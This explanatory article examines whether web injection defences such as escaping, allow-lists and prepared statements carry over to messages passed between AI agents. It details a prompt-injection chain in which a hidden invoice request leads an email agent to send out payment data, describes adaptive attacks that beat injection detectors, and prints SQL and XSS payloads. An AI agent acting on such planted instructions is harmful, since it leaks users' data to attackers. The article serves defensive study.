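# Sanitizing messages between AI agents: do the web's defences against injection carry over?

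## How one agent's output becomes another agent's instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. The harm depends on what the model can do. An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a program that runs code, and act on the results, so an agent that follows an injected instruction could email the attacker a file. Many products now run several agents together. In such a *multi-agent system*, one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides the user's request among other agents, which report back, often in plain prose. Each agent reads what another agent wrote, and some of that text originally came from a web page or an email by an unknown author.

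Web developers faced a related problem in the 1990s, when text typed into a form could become a database command. After years of failed filters, they found remedies that work. Whether those remedies also work for messages between agents depends first on how a language model receives a message.

### Tokens and roles

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The software around the model therefore joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and any tool results into a single sequence, and inserts special marker tokens to show where each part begins and whose it is. OpenAI publishes a package called harmony that converts a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as system, developer or user, into a single list of tokens.

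*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking of roles, in which system text outranks the user's text, and the model may use tool output as information but never follow it as instructions. However, the markers for these roles are only more tokens. The model has learned in training what they usually imply, and other cues can outweigh what it learned.

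Ye and colleagues measured how strongly a text's style affects the role a model assigns to it. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so the classifier could learn only the trace the markers leave. They then tested it on text whose style didn't match its marker. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, they took a conversation about gardening and relabelled all of it as user text, including the model's own reasoning. Style outweighed the label, and the classifier still scored the reasoning passages at 85% "reasoning" and 2% "user". The same kind of score also predicted whether ordinary injections would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the model's confusion about roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

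The marker is therefore a weak barrier even when it is correct, and delegation between agents makes it incorrect. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement in which a parent agent calls a child agent much as it would call any other tool, and the child treats the parent as its user. Claude Code, a coding agent, normally works this way. According to its developer, Anthropic, the parent passes down only a prompt string and gets back only the child's final message. In *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account of a home-built system, the calling agent writes the "user prompt" for the agent it calls. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, an orchestrator counts as the operator (the business deploying the model) or the user for its subagents, while anything the subagents return counts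 as information rather than instructions.

### The invoice example

Suppose a small company runs three agents. The orchestrator talks to the employee, the reader agent can only open attachments, and the email agent can search the company mailbox and send mail. A supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF. Someone has hidden a request in it, in white type on a white background, to send the company's list of customer payments to an outside address. The employee asks the orchestrator to get the invoice read and email a summary to the accounts department.

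1. The orchestrator gives the reader agent a task: open the invoice and report what is in it.
2. The reader agent opens the file, and the planted request reaches its model as tool output, the lowest-ranking role. The model does not act on the request (it has no tool for sending anything). It reports the contents of the invoice: the amount, the due date and, as a "note from the supplier", the request.
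3. The report reaches the orchestrator, again as tool output. The orchestrator does not act on the request either. It writes a task for the email agent, to send this summary to accounts, and pastes the report underneath.
4. The email agent receives that task in the place where a user's request would stand. Its model sees one message from its user with two requests in it. Nothing in the sequence records that one came from the employee and the other from a PDF.
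5. The email agent searches the mailbox, finds the payments list and sends two emails.

The company and its invoice are invented, but Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with the same structure, using a database agent in place of the reader. All three agents ran on GPT-5.2. The planted text produced the extra email even though each agent had its own protection against injection. The researchers call this failure *boundary laundering*, in which untrusted data becomes trusted input because it crossed from one agent to another.

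### Direct injection, indirect injection and the confused deputy

Injection is *direct* when the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text, and *indirect* when someone plants it in content that the model reads as data. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on systems including Bing's chatbot. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, and foresaw an email assistant that reads a hostile message and sends it on to others. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the more everyday example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the screening model to approve it for interview.

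The invoice attack is indirect, since the attacker never accesses the company's system. By step 4, though, the email agent receives a message that looks just like a request typed by its own user. Teaching that agent to distrust tool output would not help, because the planted text no longer arrives as tool output.

Computer security has an older name for a component in the email agent's position, a *confused deputy*. It holds privileges, and someone who lacks them tricks it into using them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite it, but the operating system checked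 the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority it was using to open a given file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed this, because every new sensitive file would need a new check. Hardy preferred a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would then write the user's output with access that the user had supplied.

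The email agent holds the company's authority to search and send, and it acts on a message with two authors. David C accepts the comparison but thinks a language model is worse than a classical confused deputy, because a designer can repair the deputy, whereas a model is "inherently confusable". The post recommends limiting what a confused model can do. It also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule works well for the invoice, because a supplier can write to the accounts department but cannot search the mailbox, so the agent would send the summary but not the payments list. But the system could apply the rule at step 4 only if it still knew whose text it was handling. For that it would need *provenance*, a record of where each piece of data came from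 and what it was derived from, and the pasted report has none.

### An order that cannot be refused wholesale

A designer can at least write down the right rule for a web page or an incoming email, which is that nothing in it is a command, even though models sometimes break that rule. Anthropic's constitution has a version of it, under which the model treats instructions inside documents, search results and tool results as information to weigh.

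The email agent cannot ignore every instruction it receives, because its task arrives as instructions from another agent and it would never send an email. It would have to follow the sentences the orchestrator wrote and ignore the ones the orchestrator copied, even though both arrive in the same string and in the same sort of English. Some copied instructions are also legitimate. An employee who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to follow the payment details printed on the bill. Messages sent back to the orchestrator can also mix data with instructions. If the reader agent reports that page two is missing and the supplier should resend it, the report ranks as data, but the orchestrator should probably act on it.

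### Four meanings of "sanitizing"

*Sanitizing* here means any treatment of a message intended to stop its receiver from following it as an instruction. People use the word for four different treatments.

One defence is to run each message through a *detector*, a rule or classifier that labels it as an injection or as harmless, and to block the injections. If the detector flags the supplier's "note", the report never reaches the orchestrator. The crudest detector is a list of forbidden phrases, and David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can keep rephrasing the injection.

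Another approach is to mark or escape untrusted text. Marking puts a visible boundary or an encoding around the text so that the model can tell where it came from. Escaping alters characters that would otherwise have a special effect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code escapes a subagent's final message before the parent agent reads it. The software looks for tags that only it should produce and for lines that imitate the start of a speaker's turn, and it puts a backslash into each. For an imitation tag it also adds a warning line at the top, but it never removes or rewords the subagent's text. This protects the structure of the conversation, but the request in the invoice would pass through unchanged because it is written in ordinary business English and contains nothing to escape.

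A system can also have a separate model rewrite the message, either by paraphrasing it or by deleting whatever reads like an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of DataFilter, a specially trained model that sees both the user's request and the untrusted text and strips out the hostile part, though it too has to read the hostile text.

The last treatment is to restrict the format or the channel. The reader agent might return only an amount, a date and a supplier number, which leaves no room for a sentence. Or the orchestrator might pass the report to the email agent by a separate route that the model deciding what to do cannot access. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that detecting, marking and rewriting offer no hard guarantee, because they mostly rely on how a model interprets the wording. A restricted format does not depend on the wording, but the reader agent can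 then report only information that someone anticipated and made a field for.

### Measuring a defence

*Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence in place. Judging a defence takes both measures, since an email agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero. A *false positive* is a harmless message that a detector labels as an injection, and in a chain of agents these add up. If a detector stops 2% of harmless messages and a job involves five handovers, about 10% of legitimate jobs fail, assuming the errors are independent.

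A fixed attack is written in advance and used unchanged against every defence. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs and refines the text against the particular defence under test. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a defence against any one known attack is extremely easy to build, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

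Many later studies use or extend their benchmark, AgentDojo, which simulates everyday software in four suites of tools. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in an email body or a file. One banking task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, resembles the invoice example. After the agent has run, ordinary code checks the result, for instance whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

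| Suite | What the tools handle | User tasks | Attacker goals, 2024 | Attacker goals, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud drive | 40 | 6 | 14 |
| Slack | Team chat, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, cars | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Banking | Payments, statements, accounts | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 35 |

All the growth is in the workspace suite. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government offshoot of the benchmark, contributed goals to that suite involving mass data theft. Pairing every task with every goal in the same suite gave 629 cases in 2024. The larger set gives 949, which is consistent with the "over 900" in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

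On the benchmark's leaderboard, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 69% of tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, and the attacker succeeded in 48% of cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, the figures were 89%, 77% and 7%. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation, found an attack success rate of only 31% for the same GPT-4o with the same type of attack, so small differences between studies deserve little weight. The attack was also fixed, and Inspect Evals notes that the American and British AI safety institutes have developed better ones, which are not public.

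AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, but Peters-Gill and colleagues have extended it to systems of several agents. *AgentDyn* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's design and adds tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it works.

### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search produced 27,860 matches, and a review confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, or roughly eight pages in a million. The other matches were harmless, for instance tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. A filter built from those phrases would have wrongly flagged fewer than one page in 100,000, but more than half of its alarms would have been false.

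Most of the injections they found do not resemble the invoice attack. The sites' own operators had planted 81% of the injections, many to disrupt automated scrapers or expose bots. In a wider set of 15,387, which includes results from two other search services, only 13 were attempts to extract data. The count is a minimum because it excludes email, most pages behind a login, and any wording not covered by the phrase list. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

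Khodayari and colleagues then had 13 models summarize 100 of the affected pages in several formats. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs on plain text (8% for the small models) and in 1.1% of runs on a snapshot that preserved the page's structure. The researchers attribute the difference to the loss of markup, which can reveal that a sentence was hidden from human readers. A reader agent's report removes the same clues, so by step 3 of the invoice example, the white text on a white background has become an ordinary sentence in that agent's summary.

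## How the web came to prevent injection: filters, escaping, allow-lists and prepared statements

The web's injection problem began much as the invoice attack does, with a program that pasted two people's text into one string. SQL is the language in which most programs send commands to a database. Suppose the company in the invoice example also has a web page where staff type a supplier's name and get the amounts owed. A careless programmer builds the command by joining strings:

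```
query = "SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = '" + name + "'"
```

If someone types `Acme`, the database receives a sensible command. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, it receives this:

```
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called *SQL injection*, the first quotation mark in the typed text ends the supplier's name early, and the database parses the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the visitor gets every supplier's invoices. Examples in the PHP Manual's *SQL Injection* also show attackers changing passwords, creating new administrator accounts and, on some database servers, running operating-system commands.

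*Cross-site scripting*, or XSS, is the same mistake in HTML, the language of web pages:

```
page = "<p>Hello, " + name + "!</p>"
```

If the name is `<script>alert(1)</script>`, the browser runs it as a program instead of displaying it, and gives it the same access to the page as the site's own scripts. This program only opens a message box, but a hostile one could act as the logged-in visitor. The injection is *reflected* if the site returns the text in its response to the request that contained it, and *stored* if the site saves the text and shows it to other people later.

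### Filters

PHP, the programming language that ran much of the early web, had a feature called magic quotes that was meant to protect programs automatically. It put a backslash before every quotation mark, backslash and null character in incoming data. In many databases, a backslash makes the next character ordinary text, so this would have stopped the attack on the supplier page. The feature was on by default, according to the PHP Manual's *What are Magic Quotes*.

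But PHP's magic quotes added the backslashes when the text arrived, before the program had determined where it would go. The PHP Manual's *Why not to use Magic Quotes* mentions backslashes appearing in emails sent from a form. According to thePHP.cc, a PHP consultancy, a programmer who wanted to escape text properly for a web page first had to check whether magic quotes were on and, if so, undo them.

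The protection was also incomplete for databases. Where a command expects a number, the value has no quotation marks around it, so an attacker can inject code without using any. Character encodings caused a subtler failure, which the programming site Baeldung illustrates with GBK, an encoding for Chinese. Many GBK characters take two bytes, and the second can be the byte that means a backslash on its own. An attacker sends the first byte of such a character followed by a quotation mark. The filter inserts a backslash between them, but the database reads the first byte and the backslash as one Chinese character, which leaves the quotation mark unescaped.

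Shiflett, in *Magic Quotes*, judged PHP's automatic escaping not thorough enough for any purpose. PHP's developers agreed in their *Request for Comments* that it was not the best solution to any problem. They deprecated it in version 5.3 and removed it in 5.4. According to the PHP Manual, though, it did help a few beginners "blissfully and unknowingly" write safer code.

A *web application firewall* is a separate program that inspects requests before they reach a website. Each of its rules specifies a part of the request, a pattern to look for there and an action to take. For example, a rule might block any request whose address contains "DROP TABLE", the SQL command that deletes a table. Attackers have long disguised their text to get past such patterns, and firewall vendors have added rules against the known disguises. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) left the attack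 text undisguised and changed only the parts of the request around it.

One example from Akhavani and colleagues uses the format in which browsers upload files. The sender divides the request into parts with a marker string and declares that marker at the top. The researchers declared one marker normally and another in fragments, which an old standard allows. The firewall used the normal marker and skipped everything outside the parts it separated. The website's software joined the fragments, divided the request at the other marker and read the attack. The researchers sent 373,670 test requests through five firewalls to six web frameworks and confirmed 1,207 bypasses. They count all five firewalls as bypassed in their abstract, but mark Amazon's as not bypassed in their table of results.

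The proposed fix is a proxy that checks each request against the current written standards and rewrites or rejects any that don't comply. It stopped every bypass in the study. The proxy works by removing the ambiguity that let two programs parse the same request differently, rather than by searching for attacks.

Chrome's XSS Auditor was a filter built into the browser. As the browser parsed a page, the Auditor searched for scripts that had also appeared in the request, a sign of reflected injection. If it found one, Chrome disabled the script or refused to load the page. Chromium's *XSS Auditor* notes that the tool was not designed to stop stored XSS.

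A site could defeat the Auditor by accident. Security Boulevard's *Goodbye XSS Auditor* (2019) describes a developer who deletes quotation marks from the input, hoping to prevent SQL injection. An attacker can then send a script tag with quotation marks between its letters. Deleting them leaves a working tag that no longer matches anything in the request. *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering* (2014) presented 17 flaws that allowed bypasses. According to Braun, in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*, there were so many bypasses that Chrome's security team did not treat them as security bugs.

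The Auditor could also leak information about a victim's page. In the discussion of *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019), Eric Lawrence explained that an attacker could put a guessed piece of script into a request and check whether the Auditor reacted. A reaction meant that the page contained that text. Sepez cited such leaks as a reason for removal, along with broken legitimate sites and the many ways to bypass the Auditor ("Bypasses abound"). Chrome switched the Auditor off in August 2019. Apple's browser engine kept its version until 2021, when Fulgham, in *Intent to Remove* (2021), called the benefit small and "perhaps nonexistent".

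### Escaping for the place where the text lands

Magic quotes had the right idea in the wrong place. Escaping works if it happens at the moment of insertion, when the program knows which parser will read the text and at what point. The necessary treatment varies a good deal even within one web page. Go's *Package template*, the documentation for an HTML library in the Go programming language, follows a single string, `O'Reilly: How are <i>you</i>?`, into several places:

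| Where the string goes | What the library writes |
|---|---|
| Page text | `O'Reilly: How are &lt;i&gt;you&lt;/i&gt;?` |
| A title attribute | `O&#39;Reilly: How are you?` |
| The path of a link | `O&#39;Reilly: How are %3ci%3eyou%3c/i%3e?` |
| A quoted string in a script (shortened) | `O\x27Reilly: How are \x3ci\x3eyou...?` |
| The whole address of a link | `#ZgotmplZ` |

In page text, the character `<` would open a tag, so the library replaces it with a code that the browser displays as `<`. An apostrophe is harmless there and stays as it is. In an attribute (a property of a tag, such as the title that pops up over a link), an apostrophe can end the value, so it needs a code too. Links and scripts each need different codes, which are not interchangeable. For example, a browser decodes the HTML codes in an attribute before it runs any script the attribute contains, so a dangerous quotation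 mark escaped only for HTML would be restored before the script runs.

The text before the colon in a link's address names a protocol, such as `http:`, and the protocol `javascript:` runs code. In the last row, "O'Reilly:" is not a protocol the library permits, so the library replaces the string with a harmless placeholder.

A programmer who has to choose the right treatment at every insertion will eventually choose a wrong one. Auto-escaping templates make the choice automatically. Before any data arrives, the library parses the programmer's page, identifies the context of each gap where data will go, and attaches the matching escape functions. For a search link that shows the visitor's search term in both its address and its visible text, Go attaches a URL escape followed by an attribute escape to the gap in the address, and an HTML escape to the gap in the text. If a gap's context depends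 on something the program will decide only later, the library reports an error.

Go's documentation calls the resulting guarantee the *structure preservation property*. If a template author writes a tag, the browser will interpret it as a tag whatever the untrusted data contains. The guarantee assumes that the template author is trusted. The author can also turn it off by labelling a string as safe HTML. The library then inserts the string unchanged, which makes the page vulnerable to XSS again if the string came from an untrusted source.

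### Allow-lists

An allow-list accepts only the values it contains, whereas a deny-list accepts everything except the values it contains. Allow-lists work very well when there are few legitimate values. The PHP Manual gives the example of a page that lets visitors sort products by price. The program accepts the word for descending order and treats anything else as a request for ascending order, so an attacker can only choose which of two words goes into that part of the command.

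*Content Security Policy* applied allow-lists to scripts. A website sends the browser a list of domains from which it may load scripts, and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else. Even if an attacker injects a script tag, the browser should not run the attacker's program. The designers meant this as a second layer of defence behind proper escaping.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) examined every Content Security Policy (CSP) in a Google search index of about 100 billion pages. They found 26,011 distinct policies on about 1.7 million hosts, and 94.72% of the policies gave no protection against XSS. The most common reason was a setting that lets the browser run scripts written directly into the page, which is what an injection produces. Of the policies meant to stop XSS, 88% contained this setting. Many sites depended on such scripts and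 would have needed rewriting to work without them.

Weichselbaum and colleagues could still bypass 51% of the 2,437 strict policies, which had no such setting and no wildcard that let in every domain. This was mostly because the permitted domains hosted other things, which were not flaws until a policy relied on the domain being safe. Some domains offered a service that returns data wrapped in a script and lets the caller choose the name of the function at the start. An attacker could request the script with any function name, and the browser would run it because the domain was on the list. Other domains hosted AngularJS, a popular library that evaluates expressions it finds in the page, including injected ones.

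Of the 15 domains that policies most often permitted for scripts, 14 had something an attacker could exploit in this way. Longer lists were riskier. The researchers bypassed about 95% of policies with 12 domains, the median length, while very short lists were still fairly safe. These figures are from 2016, but their cause remains. Each entry on the list allows a whole domain, and the site's developer does not control what that domain will serve.

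The researchers proposed replacing the lists of domains with a *nonce*, a new random value that the server generates for each page. The server puts the nonce in the policy and on every script tag it writes, and the browser runs only the scripts that carry it. An attacker who injects a tag cannot guess the value. The browser therefore checks who wrote the tag instead of where the script is stored, which is closer to what the site's developer wanted to know.

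### Prepared statements

All the remedies so far still place untrusted text inside a string that a parser will read. A *prepared statement* sends the command without the data. PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, part of the manual for a widely used database, sets out the exchange. For the supplier page, it amounts to this:

```
Parse:    SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = $1
Bind:     $1  is  x' OR '1'='1
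Execute
```

The program first sends a Parse message containing the command, with `$1` as a placeholder for the value. The database parses the command, which fixes its structure. The Bind message then supplies the value, and Execute runs the command. The database searches for a supplier whose name is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The value needs no escaping because the database finishes parsing the command before it receives the quotation marks.

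The PHP Manual recommends using prepared statements for all data, but it also states that a placeholder can stand only for a value. A column name or sort direction is part of the command itself, so the program has to check it against an allow-list.

*A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, 2025) shows how injection can still happen in PDO, a common PHP library for talking to databases. With MySQL, PDO by default only imitates prepared statements. It escapes the values, pastes them into the command and sends a single string. PDO finds the placeholders with its own SQL parser, which sometimes interprets a command differently from MySQL's. If a program also lets visitors name a column, an attacker can make PDO mistake part of that name for a placeholder and paste a value where its escaping does not apply. The attack no longer works when the imitation is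 switched off.

The other failure was in Drupal, a system for running websites. Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026) explains that visitors could supply a list whose entries had labels, and on sites that used PostgreSQL the labels could end up in the text of the placeholders. The values went to the database separately, but the labels became part of the command. Drupal's fix replaced the visitor's labels with plain numbers. Drupal published it on May 20, 2026, and reported attempts to exploit the flaw two days later. In both cases, a stranger's text had got into the command string, and sending values separately does not protect against text that is already there.

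### Second-order injection

A value saved safely with a prepared statement can still cause an injection in a later query. Suppose a supplier registers under the name `x' OR '1'='1`. The registration page uses a prepared statement, so the database stores the name exactly as typed. Later, another program lists each supplier's invoices. Its programmer trusts the names because they come from the company's own database, and builds the SQL command by joining strings. The quotation mark after `x` now ends the name early, the database reads the rest as part of the command, and the supplier's list includes everyone's invoices.

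This is *second-order injection*. The component that received the hostile text handled it properly, so an automated scanner that tests the registration page will find nothing wrong. The failure happened in another component, which never received input directly from an outsider. The web's defence is to bind every value when building a command, even one from a supposedly trusted source. The email agent in the invoice example is in the same position as the program that writes the statements, since it receives the planted request from another agent inside the system.

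How completely these remedies solved the problem depends on what one counts. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. Both can be right, because the ranking compares kinds of flaw and does not count affected websites. Most of the remaining cases occur because programmers don't use the remedies or apply them incompletely.

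### Four conditions behind the remedies

Argyros and Stais (2016) write in *Another Brick off The Wall* that "Code Injection is a Parsing Problem". The defences that worked relied on four features of the languages they protected.

SQL and HTML each have a *formal grammar*, a set of written rules that determines which parts of a string are commands and which are values. Without these rules, Go's library could not identify the context of a gap, and "part of the command" would have no exact meaning.

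They also have a *deterministic parser*, which always gives the same string the same structure, and a programmer can work out that structure in advance. This helps only if the defence and the target parse the text the same way. The firewall bypasses, the GBK half-character problem and the PDO flaw all happened because two programs parsed the same text differently.

At any given place in a command or page, only a finite set of special characters can end a value and begin something else. An escape function can therefore cover them all if it knows the place and the encoding. PHP's magic quotes escaped the same characters everywhere, so they were wrong in most places.

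Finally, the engine *never has to interpret the data*. A database finds Acme's invoices by comparing one sequence of characters with another, regardless of what "Acme" means. A browser can display the text of a comment without executing it. Prepared statements depend on this feature most, because they keep the value away from the parser altogether.

A language model that reads English provides none of the four. The request planted in the invoice had no special character to escape. A model can be set to give the same output for the same input, but no written grammar lets anyone predict which sentences it will follow. Interpretation is also the reason for using a model, since the reader agent cannot summarize an invoice without working out what it says.

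### Whether the comparison misleads

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A database engine executes instructions and stores or uses data, and a parameterized query keeps the two separate. Inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Detectors, training and markers around untrusted text all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. The danger is that security staff who know the web may expect a fix to arrive, buy a product marketed as one, and connect models to systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

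Simon Willison (2025) reaches a similar judgement. He argues that parameterized queries protect completely when a programmer applies them correctly, and that if the web's measures had been only 99% effective, no system built on a relational database would be safe. He is answering people who often tell him that a defence which works 99% of the time is worth having because no security measure is perfect. The arithmetic supports his argument when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%.

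Prepared statements can fail too, as the flaws in PDO and Drupal show, but Willison's claim allows for such mistakes. Somebody reports the error, the programmer corrects it, and the protection is complete again, as happened with Drupal. When a model follows one planted request in a hundred, there is no faulty line of code to correct. A 99% defence still reduces the number of successful attacks, and David C recommends making attacks harder as one measure among several, but a payment system cannot rely on such a defence.

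Others hold that the web's lesson does transfer, provided that ordinary software outside the model keeps commands separate from data. They look for the grammar and the parser in the program that runs the agents, which is conventional code, rather than in the model. That program can fix the sequence of actions before any untrusted text arrives, much as the Parse message fixes a command, and then pass the text along as a value. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google and ETH Zurich, works this way.

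David C's post is less opposed to this than its title suggests. It recommends that ordinary software, not another model, enforce the limits on a confused model, and it cites the Google and ETH Zurich work as an early example. The two positions are compatible because one concerns what happens inside a model and the other concerns the software around it. The main difficulty with relying on the surrounding software is that it may limit how much useful work an agent can do, since the part that plans may not read the documents. Even perfect separation would not stop some attacks. A prepared statement guarantees that a bank account number cannot alter the command that stores it, but does not check whether the number belongs to the supplier or a fraudster.

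## Injection detectors under adaptive attack

A detector screens an agent's messages for injection, much as a web application firewall screens a website's traffic for attacks. A developer can add one without changing the agent or its model, so it is the easiest kind of sanitizing to try. In the invoice example, a detector could screen both the reader agent's report and the task that the orchestrator writes for the email agent.

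### How detectors work

The simplest detectors are keyword rules, which block any message containing a listed phrase, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions. An attacker can find their gaps by trial and error. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack on a chatbot that blocked requests mentioning its "system prompt" but answered ones about its "prompt instructions". The attacking program kept the second phrase and, after a few rewordings, extracted nearly everything the chatbot was supposed to hide.

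Most newer detectors are small classifiers. Developers start with a compact language model, often from the BERT family, and train it further on a mix of harmless prompts and known injections. The classifier then gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks anything above a threshold, usually 0.5. Many of these models can process only 512 tokens at once, so the software has to split longer messages and score each piece, or the end goes unchecked.

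A classifier learns whatever separated injections from harmless text in its training data, and that can be something incidental. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on AgentDojo tool outputs that contained no injections. One detector, PIGuard, gave the output "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the highest possible. Formatting caused some of the false positives. In a related test, removing the field names from the tool outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about as many injections as before.

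Liu also compared the detectors with each one's threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contained 1,116 BIPIA examples. The attack texts in Liu's test were not among them, but came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document.

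### The attack loop

All of these scores come from fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12, including defences that mark untrusted text or train the model to resist injection.

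Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps:

1. *Propose* one or more candidate texts.
2. *Score* each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. *Select* the most promising ones.
4. *Update* the method of writing candidates, and start again.

The loop took four forms. A gradient attack needs full access to the model, because it uses the model's internal parameters to estimate which tokens to replace and with what. It often fails because small changes in wording have unpredictable effects, and Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes a candidate, sees the result and tries again for five rounds. Training then adjusts that model's weights to make texts like the successful ones more likely. This attack achieved almost nothing at first against Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether a model can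 still repeat a secret word after reading the suspect text. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into one that fully worked.

The third form, search, was the main attack used against detectors. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a sample of earlier attempts with their results and writes new variants. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail would not show which failures came close. The software keeps the best candidates of different lengths and styles so that the search doesn't narrow too early, and it stops after 800 queries. The fourth form was a contest in which people wrote the attacks.

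In the detector tests, the search also received the detector's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. An outsider sending an invoice would not normally see either. But three of the four detectors in the study are available to download (one requires accepting a licence), so an attacker could test attacks on a private copy.

### Results against four detectors

Three of the detectors are small classifiers of the kind described above: one from the security company Protect AI, Meta's PromptGuard, and PIGuard. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

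| Detector | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, so it would have had a perfect score in a conventional evaluation. The adaptive search still got past it in 71% of cases, and half of those successes took no more than 46 queries. The agent completed 72 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks without a detector but only 38 with PIGuard, and the Protect AI detector reduced task completion by as much. PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before but barely slowed the search.

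Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage at a practical false positive rate. Liu later found that PIGuard caught 2% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate, which suggests that they were right.

The search's success rate also depended on the model the detector protected. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a detector, 49% with PIGuard, and 75% with PromptGuard.

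A detector can also test behaviour instead of wording. MELON, another defence in the study, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the tool outputs. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, something in those outputs must have caused them. MELON stopped all the fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search succeeded in 89% of cases. Once the attacking model had information about how MELON worked, it wrote conditional injections with instructions to take the harmful action during the real task but do nothing unusual during a summary.

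### The contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an AgentDojo task with an attacker's goal, and contestants wrote the text that the agent would find in a tool's output. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The shortest successful text on each challenge won $200, which gave people a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

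The contestants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, the contestants together succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario while the search had a single run. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The collective figure is still the relevant one for a company that accepts email from anyone.

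Success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without a defence and 23.8% worked against PromptGuard, though the detector presumably did not help the attackers. Nasr and colleagues warn that many submissions came from beginners and people who spammed the form, so an average over submissions is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

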